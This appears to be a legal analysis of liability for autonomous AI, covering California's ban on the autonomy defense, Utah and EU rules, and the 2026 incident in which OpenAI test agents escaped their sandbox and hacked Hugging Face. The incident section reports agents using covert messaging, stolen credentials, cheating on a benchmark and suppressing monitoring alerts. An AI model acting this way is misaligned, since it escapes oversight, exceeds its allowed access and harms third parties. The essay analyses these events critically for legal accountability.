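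A carmaker therefore has a reason to classify a system as less autonomous than it is. Suppose a system will cause crashes costing $10 million a year. If the maker sells it as driver assistance and juries divide fault as they did in *Benavides*, drivers bear $6.7 million and the maker bears $3.3 million. If the maker sells it as fully self-driving, it could bear the whole $10 million. The driver-assistance label could therefore save the maker $6.7 million a year without preventing any crashes. Punitive damages make this risky, but a company may expect most cases to settle quietly.

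Companies also have an incentive to describe their cars as "self-driving", because the term helps sell them. From 7 January 2027, companies in Britain may use that term, and others such as "driverless", only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves. This should stop a company from telling customers that its car drives itself and then arguing in court that the customer was driving. However, it does not stop a company from keeping a human responsible by never applying for authorisation.

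London's first robotaxi service shows how much the choice of legal category matters. Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026, with software driving and a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the companies had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so the driver remains legally responsible for the whole journey. A permit scheme for driverless services was available, but no operator in London had completed even its first stage. Keeping a trained driver in a new service is a sensible precaution, so this arrangement is not evidence that the companies were avoiding liability, but it does make the driver legally responsible for software that someone else wrote.

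AI developers could use the same method. The developer of the purchasing agent might call it an "assistant" and require the hotel group, by contract, to approve every message, while designing it to send 300 messages an hour, more than anyone could read properly. A court would have to look at how customers use the agent, and what its developer knew about that, before accepting that a human was in charge.

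## California's ban on the autonomy defense

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred companies from defending a lawsuit by arguing that their AI system caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the ban, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. A developer may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, and that argument could achieve some of what the autonomy defense would have.

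### What section 1714.46 covers

The bill added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy. In *Artificial intelligence* (2025), its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the bill to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models. California courts therefore don't have to sort systems into "automated" and "autonomous" ones, as they would under Shrestha's test.

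Subsection (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts points out that this covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that deploys it. A deployer loses the defense even if it can't see how the model operates, which gives it a reason to negotiate harder over who pays for such claims. The bill as introduced covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. With "modified" added, a company that retrains someone else's model and sells it can't avoid the ban by claiming that it neither developed nor used the model.

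Under subsection (c), defendants may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". They may also present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", meaning someone else's share of the blame.

The first item is oddly drafted because it treats causation and foreseeability as affirmative defenses. A defendant has to prove an affirmative defense, such as that the plaintiff sued too late. But the plaintiff usually has to prove causation and foreseeability, so a defendant can win on them without proving anything. Legislators presumably meant that defendants could contest both as before. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, read the statute this way and add that it does not create strict liability.

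### Why legislators acted before the courts

The bill's two sponsors were the Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego's law school, and the Organization for Social Media Safety. In *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, the institute argued that victims would have no recourse if companies could blame their machines, because AI "doesn't carry liability insurance, doesn't have bank accounts". It also argued that developers would have less reason to be careful. It compared developers to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't blame the dog.

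The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) found no example of a defendant using the autonomy defense successfully, and the Assembly's privacy committee doubted that it would work. The ban's sponsors wanted to settle the question anyway, because courts can be slow. They told legislators that it had taken 25 years to establish that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner store.

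The institute also predicted fewer motions, fewer appeals and earlier settlements. The Senate Appropriations Committee, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025), worried instead that plaintiffs with better odds might file suits they would otherwise have dropped. It put the state's staff costs at about $10,500 for each day in court. Both effects are plausible, and neither side estimated how many cases there would be.

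TechNet, a network of technology executives, argued that the bill risked imposing strict liability because it removed arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The privacy committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. Chamber of Progress, another opponent, objected that legislators were deciding what defendants could not say before anyone had worked out when plaintiffs could sue. This objection has some merit, since the ban removes one defense without creating any new claim.

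By June 2025, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had narrowed their objection. They accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. On September 2 the Senate added subsection (c), which names those three subjects. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition, but the Senate's floor analysis, printed a day later, still listed both groups as opponents. The Assembly had passed the earlier version by 70 votes to 1, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final vote of 78 to 0.

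### The laptop case in a California court

Suppose the laptop dealer, the hotel group and the developer are all in California, and the dealer sues the other two for negligence. Before release, the developer ran 20,000 simulated negotiations, in which the agent never invented a safety notice. The developer also included a setting that held unusual messages for a person to approve, but the hotel group switched it off. The table shows how a court would probably treat the developer's arguments.

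| Developer's argument | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to lie, so the developer did not cause the loss | Barred |
| The agent's choice was a superseding cause | Barred |
| The jury should assign part of the fault to the agent | Probably barred |
| The developer tested carefully and had no reason to expect invented notices | Open |
| The dealer was closing down and would have sold at that price anyway | Open |
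| The hotel group was careless to switch off the approval setting | Open |
| A hacker took over the agent and wrote the notice | Open |
| Autonomous agents are so unpredictable that nobody could have foreseen this | Disputed |

The ban on assigning fault to the agent could matter a great deal in cases of physical injury. Since 1986, each defendant in California has had to pay damages for pain and suffering only in proportion to its own fault. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, a jury might value her pain and suffering at $1 million. If the jury could put 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the software, she would lose $400,000, because the software has no money. The Wisconsin jury in the case of the injured teacher did something similar when it put part of the fault on a fourth-grader. A developer might try to call its agent an "entity" under subsection (c) and assign it a share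 of the fault, but that would still be the barred argument.

The dealer's loss is purely economic, and California still lets a victim collect all economic losses from any one of several defendants at fault. If the jury blamed both companies, the dealer could recover the full $50,000 from either, and the companies would then argue about how to divide it.

The ban seems to change little when a company has plainly been careless. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis before the vote, gives the example of a company that skips recommended safety checks on its navigation software to save money. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and badly injures a pedestrian. According to the analysis, the pedestrian wins under the new law if she shows flaws in the design or testing, whatever the software "decided".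 She would very likely have won under the old law too, because skipping the checks was ordinary negligence. If the company had done every reasonable check and found no problem, the ban would not help her.

The ban doesn't help with claims that require intent either. The privacy committee asked how fraud, defamation or discrimination law would apply when an AI system causes the harm. The laptop dealer's fraud claim would still fail because no human knew that the recall notice was false, and removing a defense doesn't supply that knowledge.

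Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, have proposed a way to fill it. As Lee and colleagues describe their framework, a court would decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule, and then attribute it to a company or person. The court would consider:

- how far the system went beyond what a human had directed
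- whether it kept pursuing a goal in spite of obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behavior
- where the deployer used it, and how vulnerable the users were

No court has adopted this as a test. Under it, an agent that made up the fake recall itself would look more like an intentional wrongdoer than one that followed a script, so its autonomy could help the dealer prove fraud against the companies.

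### Autonomy as an argument about foreseeability

Lawyers are most likely to fight over the last row of the table. According to the final Assembly analysis, defendants might argue that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", and the bill is meant to block that argument. But subsection (c) expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. The privacy committee had quoted the same sentence from an earlier analysis in May, four months before the Senate added subsection (c), and the Assembly's staff probably kept it without updating it. A court would normally follow the words of the statute, so the developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

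Whether the argument should succeed depends on the developer's evidence. The developer might present its test results, what other companies knew at the time and what researchers had published about similar systems. This evidence is about the developer's own knowledge and care, and it would be just as relevant in a case about a faulty brake. Or the developer might say only that its agent makes its own decisions and that nobody can predict them. That comes very close to asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and a judge could reasonably exclude it. Saying this to a jury is also risky, because the company would be admitting that it knew about the risk.

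California judges consider the harm in general terms when they decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. They ask whether its kind of conduct is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm that occurred, which here would be deception in a negotiation. Jurors look more closely at the particular facts when they decide whether the defendant was careless, so the developer's best chance is probably with them.

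The developer can still say that it took reasonable care, but its clean test record doesn't rule out lying. If an agent lies in none of 20,000 independent trials, its true rate of lying could be as high as about 3 in 20,000, by the usual rule of thumb for 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that conducts a million negotiations a year would tell 150 lies. Real dealers may also provoke behavior that simulated ones don't.

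Jurors may not be sympathetic to the foreseeability argument anyway. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. California is already arguing along these lines in its suit over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

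No reported ruling appears to have applied section 1714.46 by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how judges will distinguish evidence about foreseeability from the barred defense.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Google's summaries

Legislators most often cited a Canadian small-claims case. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, that he could pay full fare and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees.

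According to the tribunal's decision, which the privacy committee quotes at length, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". News reports, and the California analyses that relied on them, attribute the separate-entity argument to Air Canada itself. The best-known example of the autonomy defense may therefore be Rivers's unflattering paraphrase of a different argument. Air Canada's actual argument would also have excused it from liability for its human staff, contrary to the ordinary rule of employer liability.

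*Moffatt* is also weak evidence of how courts would treat a highly autonomous system. Air Canada had deployed the chatbot, and nobody sued its developer. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, so it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a static page or a chatbot. It would be harder for a judge to treat an agent that negotiates with strangers for days as part of a website. The decision does not bind American courts, and Lee and colleagues describe it as a straightforward dispute about misleading a consumer.

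In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the arguments that users can check the information and generally know not to trust AI blindly. It regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Neither argument was about the software's autonomy, but the court's reasoning leaves little room for an autonomy defense, because if the summaries are Google's own statements, it hardly matters that no employee wrote them.

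Schneier estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower. Most errors are also harmless, but their number still explains why Google might want a defense. Schneier argues that excusing companies for their AI's mistakes would give them a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with software, because they would be liable only for the humans' mistakes.

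American defendants have mostly relied on other arguments, such as freedom of speech and the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old's use of a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims go forward. Lee and colleagues note that the court relied on allegations about the product's design, foreseeability and each defendant's role, and did not have to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person.

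### Utah's narrower rule

Utah acted before California with its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024. Under the act, a company accused of breaking a consumer protection law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with it. If a shop's chatbot invents a "was $400, now $90" discount, the shop can't blame the chatbot when the division investigates.

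Utah's rule covers only generative AI, and it would not stop the developer in the laptop case from raising an autonomy defense against an ordinary negligence claim. But it is firmer than California's in that it names the statement and the act, which leaves a company no obvious way to reframe the defense. The company may still dispute whether the particular consumer law requires knowledge or intent.

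### The European Union's two directives

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims bring fault-based claims. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's fault law still governs these claims.

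The other directive, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), survived. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. When technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a victim who shows that either is likely can ask the court to presume it.

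Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. These provisions answer a question about skills that a robot teaches itself, which the European Parliament's 2017 resolution had left open.

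Suppose a kitchen robot learns, six months after delivery, to save time by leaving a gas burner on, and starts a fire. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that remain within its control. The manufacturer therefore can't use this defense if it can still update the robot.

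Under a defense that comes closer to autonomy, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defense. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect at any time while the manufacturer controlled the product, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A developer would have to show that the best available science could not have revealed the problem, which is much harder than showing that the system made its own choice.

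The European rules make some claims much easier to prove but leave others, including the laptop dealer's, unchanged. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, loss of personal data, and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. It would not compensate the dealer's business for a bad bargain. California's ban covers the dealer's kind of claim but makes it no easier to prove.

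### Bills to protect developers

Some legislators want to limit liability instead. SB 813, a 2025 California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have created a presumption against liability for harm from AI systems certified by private organizations that the state attorney general had chosen. Victims could still have won by rebutting the presumption. Supporters thought legal certainty would persuade companies to accept outside safety standards.

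U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI makes when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use it to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models and keep it up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. Lummis argued that developers need predictable rules and that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give.

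SB 813 would reward certification, not autonomy. The RISE Act would protect a developer when a trained human stands between the software and the client, so the case for protection would weaken as the AI worked more independently. A legal research tool that a lawyer checks could qualify, but an agent that gave legal advice directly to the public would not fit the bill's reasoning.

Under the certification bill, if a certified purchasing agent cheats the dealer, the dealer must overcome the presumption without having seen the tests the certifier relied on. Certifiers might also compete for developers' business by being lenient. The presumption could still be worth having if certification prevented enough harm, but the dealer would be worse off while most of the benefit went to other people.

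President Trump has also issued an executive order that seeks to challenge and pre-empt state AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argues that companies will still face lawsuits over how they design their systems. An executive order alone cannot repeal California's statute, and ordinary negligence law would still apply if a court struck the statute down.

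### Would jurors blame developers less?

A ban matters more if the forbidden argument would have persuaded jurors, and a few experiments suggest that it might. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a story about an AI system that risks poisoning the public by using a new kind of fertilizer. The system had more sophisticated abilities in some versions of the story than in others. The results suggested that people shifted more blame from the human user to the system when the system was more sophisticated.

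Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2021), in *Attributing Blame to Robots*, asked people to divide the blame for failed tasks among a human, a robot and the surrounding conditions. People blamed a robot described as autonomous almost as much as the human, and one described as non-autonomous almost as little as the conditions.

Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. This seemed to be because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. Of the three papers, this one is the most relevant to a court, although it compares software with people rather than comparing software at different levels of autonomy.

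These experiments mostly concern users and employers rather than developers, and jurors hear far more than the short story given to participants. They learn what the company tested and what it ignored, and a lawyer tells them that the software cannot pay damages. The jurors in *Benavides* put most of the blame on the driver but still awarded large punitive damages against Tesla.

If the effect carries over to real trials, California's ban will remove only part of it. To prove the case, the dealer has to tell the jury what the agent did, and jurors can conclude for themselves that the agent was to blame. A judge could reduce the risk by instructing them that the agent's independence is no excuse and that they may not assign the agent a share of the fault.

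## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked the hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it. These facts are about as favorable to the autonomy defense as a developer could have, and the agents' independence probably does protect OpenAI in one area of law, the criminal hacking statutes.

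### The test and the escape

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. Its August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that these models had fewer safeguards than the ones OpenAI offers to the public, because the company wanted to learn what they could do. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no known solution.

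Agents with different tasks were supposed to work separately and without internet access, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). But during training in May, agents found weaknesses in a shared internal service and used it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. By July, agents stuck on ExploitGym were looking for answers on other companies' computers. During the attack, 93% of the tasks they discussed on their improvised message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

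Most of the agents had already worked out the right answer from material online. Some had also read that the scoring program would check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents' written reasoning shows that they noticed the problem. One wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", but that it still had a goal to reach. Prosecutors would treat a note like that from a human hacker as strong evidence against the hacker.

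### How many agents, and for how long?

Published figures for the number of agents differ mainly because they count different things. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the fullest set to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The "hundreds" of agents in California's complaint are presumably those 700.

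Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events in the attack. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, gives the number as roughly 17,600, which looks like the same count with less rounding.

Sources give different dates for the attack. According to the complaint, it lasted about two and a half days. But Hugging Face traced the first recovered action to the early hours of July 9, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI dates the break-in to Hugging Face's servers to July 11 and 12, so the complaint's figure probably covers only the time the agents spent inside those servers. An early Reuters report, repeated in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, put the agents' first escape between July 11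 and 13. OpenAI later reported that an agent had reached the internet on May 26, and agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

### Who noticed, and what the agents harmed

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and its staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company still did not know who was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. It had first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers.

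OpenAI says that one of its own alerts led staff to the agents on July 19, and that they connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. But California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face discovered the break-in several days before OpenAI did.

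Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. OpenAI adds that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and that some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and into an account at another service that OpenAI did not name. Most of the known harm was the work of investigating the breach, repairing systems and replacing credentials.

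### Rogue agents or a foreseeable failure?

Early news coverage, such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), described a machine that had turned on its maker. OpenAI's August account fits this reading fairly well. In it, the company calls the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI was a victim too, since the agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

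Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Both readings can be right. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the Crumbleys did not want their son to shoot anyone. The Michigan judges still asked what the parents should have expected, and Bonta wants the same question put to OpenAI. The company's own reports supply much of his evidence:

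| Date | Warning | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
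| July 4–8 | Agents overloaded the shared service until it failed; OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests | Staff did not yet understand what the board and the internet access meant for containment |

OpenAI would gain little in a negligence case by arguing that one team failed to tell another, because the law usually treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company.

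Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, assured the public that it tested models under strict control, and deliberately left out or removed protections during tests. According to Headwaters Wire, he further accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Jurors may take a company's policy as evidence of what it thought was prudent, though breaking that policy isn't negligence in itself.

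His most striking allegation is that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. How much this proves depends on when those incidents happened and when OpenAI learned of them. Sixty escapes that the company knew about in June would make July's attack look very foreseeable. If OpenAI found most of the incidents afterwards, by searching old records, they are better evidence that the next attack is foreseeable than that this one was. The same caution applies to an October disclosure, described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

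OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI may have a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is an awkward defense, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, the risk was foreseeable. A company also isn't excused because its competitors are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of their competitors didn't carry them either.

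OpenAI has a stronger argument that it couldn't have foreseen the details. Its agents exploited previously unreported flaws in its own systems and in Hugging Face's. OpenAI also says it discovered only after the attack that cheating had been increasing during training, using monitoring it had improved with what it learned from the attack. Jurors who know about the attack may underestimate how unclear the signs were in June. But OpenAI had to foresee only the general kind of harm. It had set agents to work on breaking into software, with reduced safeguards, and it already knew that some of them had found ways onto the internet.

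The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had published a 23-page account by late July. OpenAI and outside investigators published theirs in August. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that the company answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

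### Where autonomy does protect a developer

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to intentionally break in and cause damage, even if the damage was reckless or accidental, or to knowingly send a program or command with the intent to damage a computer. A developer that did not intend to enter Hugging Face's computers or damage them has committed none of these crimes.

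The leading case on intent concerns Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in November 1988 released a "worm", a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to expose security flaws and had tried to limit the copying so that nobody would notice. He badly underestimated the rate of copying, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers crashed or stopped responding. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

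In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected Morris's argument that prosecutors had to prove he had intended the damage. They had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, and he had written the worm to enter computers he had no right to use. It made no difference that the worm spread without further help from him.

*Morris* therefore helps prosecutors when a developer sends an agent into someone else's computer and the agent does more damage than expected. It doesn't help them with the Hugging Face attack, because no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to go there. Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which is different from intending a break-in.

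If OpenAI had given the test to 700 employees instead, and they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers, prosecutors could charge the employees and probably OpenAI too. Federal law generally holds a corporation responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The agents did much the same thing, and one noted that it was probably unauthorized. But an agent is not a person who can commit a crime, so there is no guilty employee whose intent the law could attribute to the company.

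This gap does grow with autonomy. When a simple program breaks into a computer, prosecutors can usually find the intent in its code or in the command someone typed, but they may find no human intent if a system chose its own target. According to Liu, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said at the September hearing that such systems fit awkwardly with criminal laws that have usually required prosecutors to prove what a person intended.

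Under the present federal statute, recklessness counts only toward the damage, and only after an intentional break-in. A person is reckless, in the usual criminal sense, if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI did this when it restarted the tests in July, but Congress would have to create a new offense to cover it, such as recklessly releasing or running an agent that then breaks into other people's computers.

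Even then, prosecutors would need to show who knew what. One team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, on-call staff dealt with an alert in June, and other people handled the outage in July. Perhaps none of them knew enough to be reckless. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been more skeptical of this approach, especially where the crime requires intent.

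There are good reasons to keep the criminal law narrow. In 1986 Congress tightened the wording from "knowingly" to "intentionally" because it did not want to punish people who accessed someone else's files by accident. A student whose badly written program collects pages from the wrong server shouldn't risk prison for it. The protection is also limited to developers who didn't intend the unauthorized access. If a company tells an agent to get a rival's data by any means, leaving the method to the agent doesn't protect the company if prosecutors can prove what it wanted.

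The gap affects some civil claims as well. Victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but only if someone violated it, so Hugging Face would have to prove the same intent. Congress also expressly ruled out suits under the act for negligently designed software.

### Claims that do not require intent to break in

Bonta chose claims that avoid the problem. The table compares them with claims under the hacking statutes and with an ordinary negligence suit.

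| Claim | State of mind required | Main result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking statute | Intent to enter without authorization, or to cause damage | Criminal punishment, or damages for some victims |
| California's computer-access law | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it | Criminal punishment, or damages and an injunction for the computer's owner |
| Negligence | None, but the company must have been careless | Damages for the victim |
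| Public nuisance | No intent to harm, though knowledge of the danger can matter | A court order to remove the danger |
| Unfair competition | None for most claims | An injunction and civil penalties |

Hugging Face's own natural claim would be negligence. It would argue that a careful company would have stopped the tests after the June alert or built a stronger sandbox. If Hugging Face sued in California, the ban on the autonomy defense would keep OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face's own security was partly at fault.

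The kind of loss could be a bigger obstacle, because Californian courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial harm. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied the neighborhood around them. Hugging Face has a stronger case because the agents entered its own computers, but much of its loss was staff time and consultants' fees. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that courts should extend the duty of care to economic harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Under this proposal, the victim could also take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness when the model's conduct closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong. A break-in with stolen credentials would seem to qualify, and so might the fake recall notice in the laptop case.

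Strict liability is an imperfect fit for the attack. Product liability normally applies to products a company has put on the market, and the research model that led the attack was for internal use only. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but usually only where a serious risk of physical harm remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Bonta argues that reasonable care would have prevented the attack.

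A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In a similar case against OpenAI, the company's own warnings about AI-powered attacks would be evidence of what it knew. OpenAI can reply that old paint stays on the walls, whereas the company has ended the test and tightened its controls. This is probably one reason Bonta stresses the other incidents, which he says include attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information.

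California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" means likely to deceive the public, so the state can win without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to lie about its safeguards. The state's claim is much easier to prove than the fraud claim that fails for the laptop dealer, because Bonta relies on OpenAI's statements about its testing and doesn't have to attribute an agent's lie to the company.

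According to Headwaters Wire, the state wants the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group to each pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as a violation, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million. Counting each person who saw misleading statements could raise the total further. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged practices, and it wants a court order changing how the company operates. The order might matter more than the money, because a company that disobeys one can be held in contempt of court.

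### LASST's lawsuit

The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, seven weeks before the state did. LASST alleges that the attack violated California's computer-access law. It seeks an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, but doesn't ask for damages. Liu reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" while acknowledging that the breach was serious.

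LASST has a harder case than Bonta in two respects. The California law applies to people who "knowingly" gain or cause access without permission, and OpenAI says it didn't know. The law also lets the owner or lessee of a computer or data sue if they have suffered damage or loss. As an advocacy group, LASST would have to show such a loss of its own or find another legal basis for its claim.

Hacking is already illegal, but LASST's injunction against breaking into computers would apply to what OpenAI's agents do. OpenAI could therefore have to answer for a future break-in that no employee intended. Judges generally won't hold a company in contempt if it took all reasonable steps to obey an order, so a contempt ruling could still depend on how careful OpenAI had been.

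### The FTC and the word "rogue"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has objected to "anthropomorphizing" AI tools. His objection undercuts the account that blames a rogue agent. If an agent is a tool, only the people who made or used it can be responsible for the harm.

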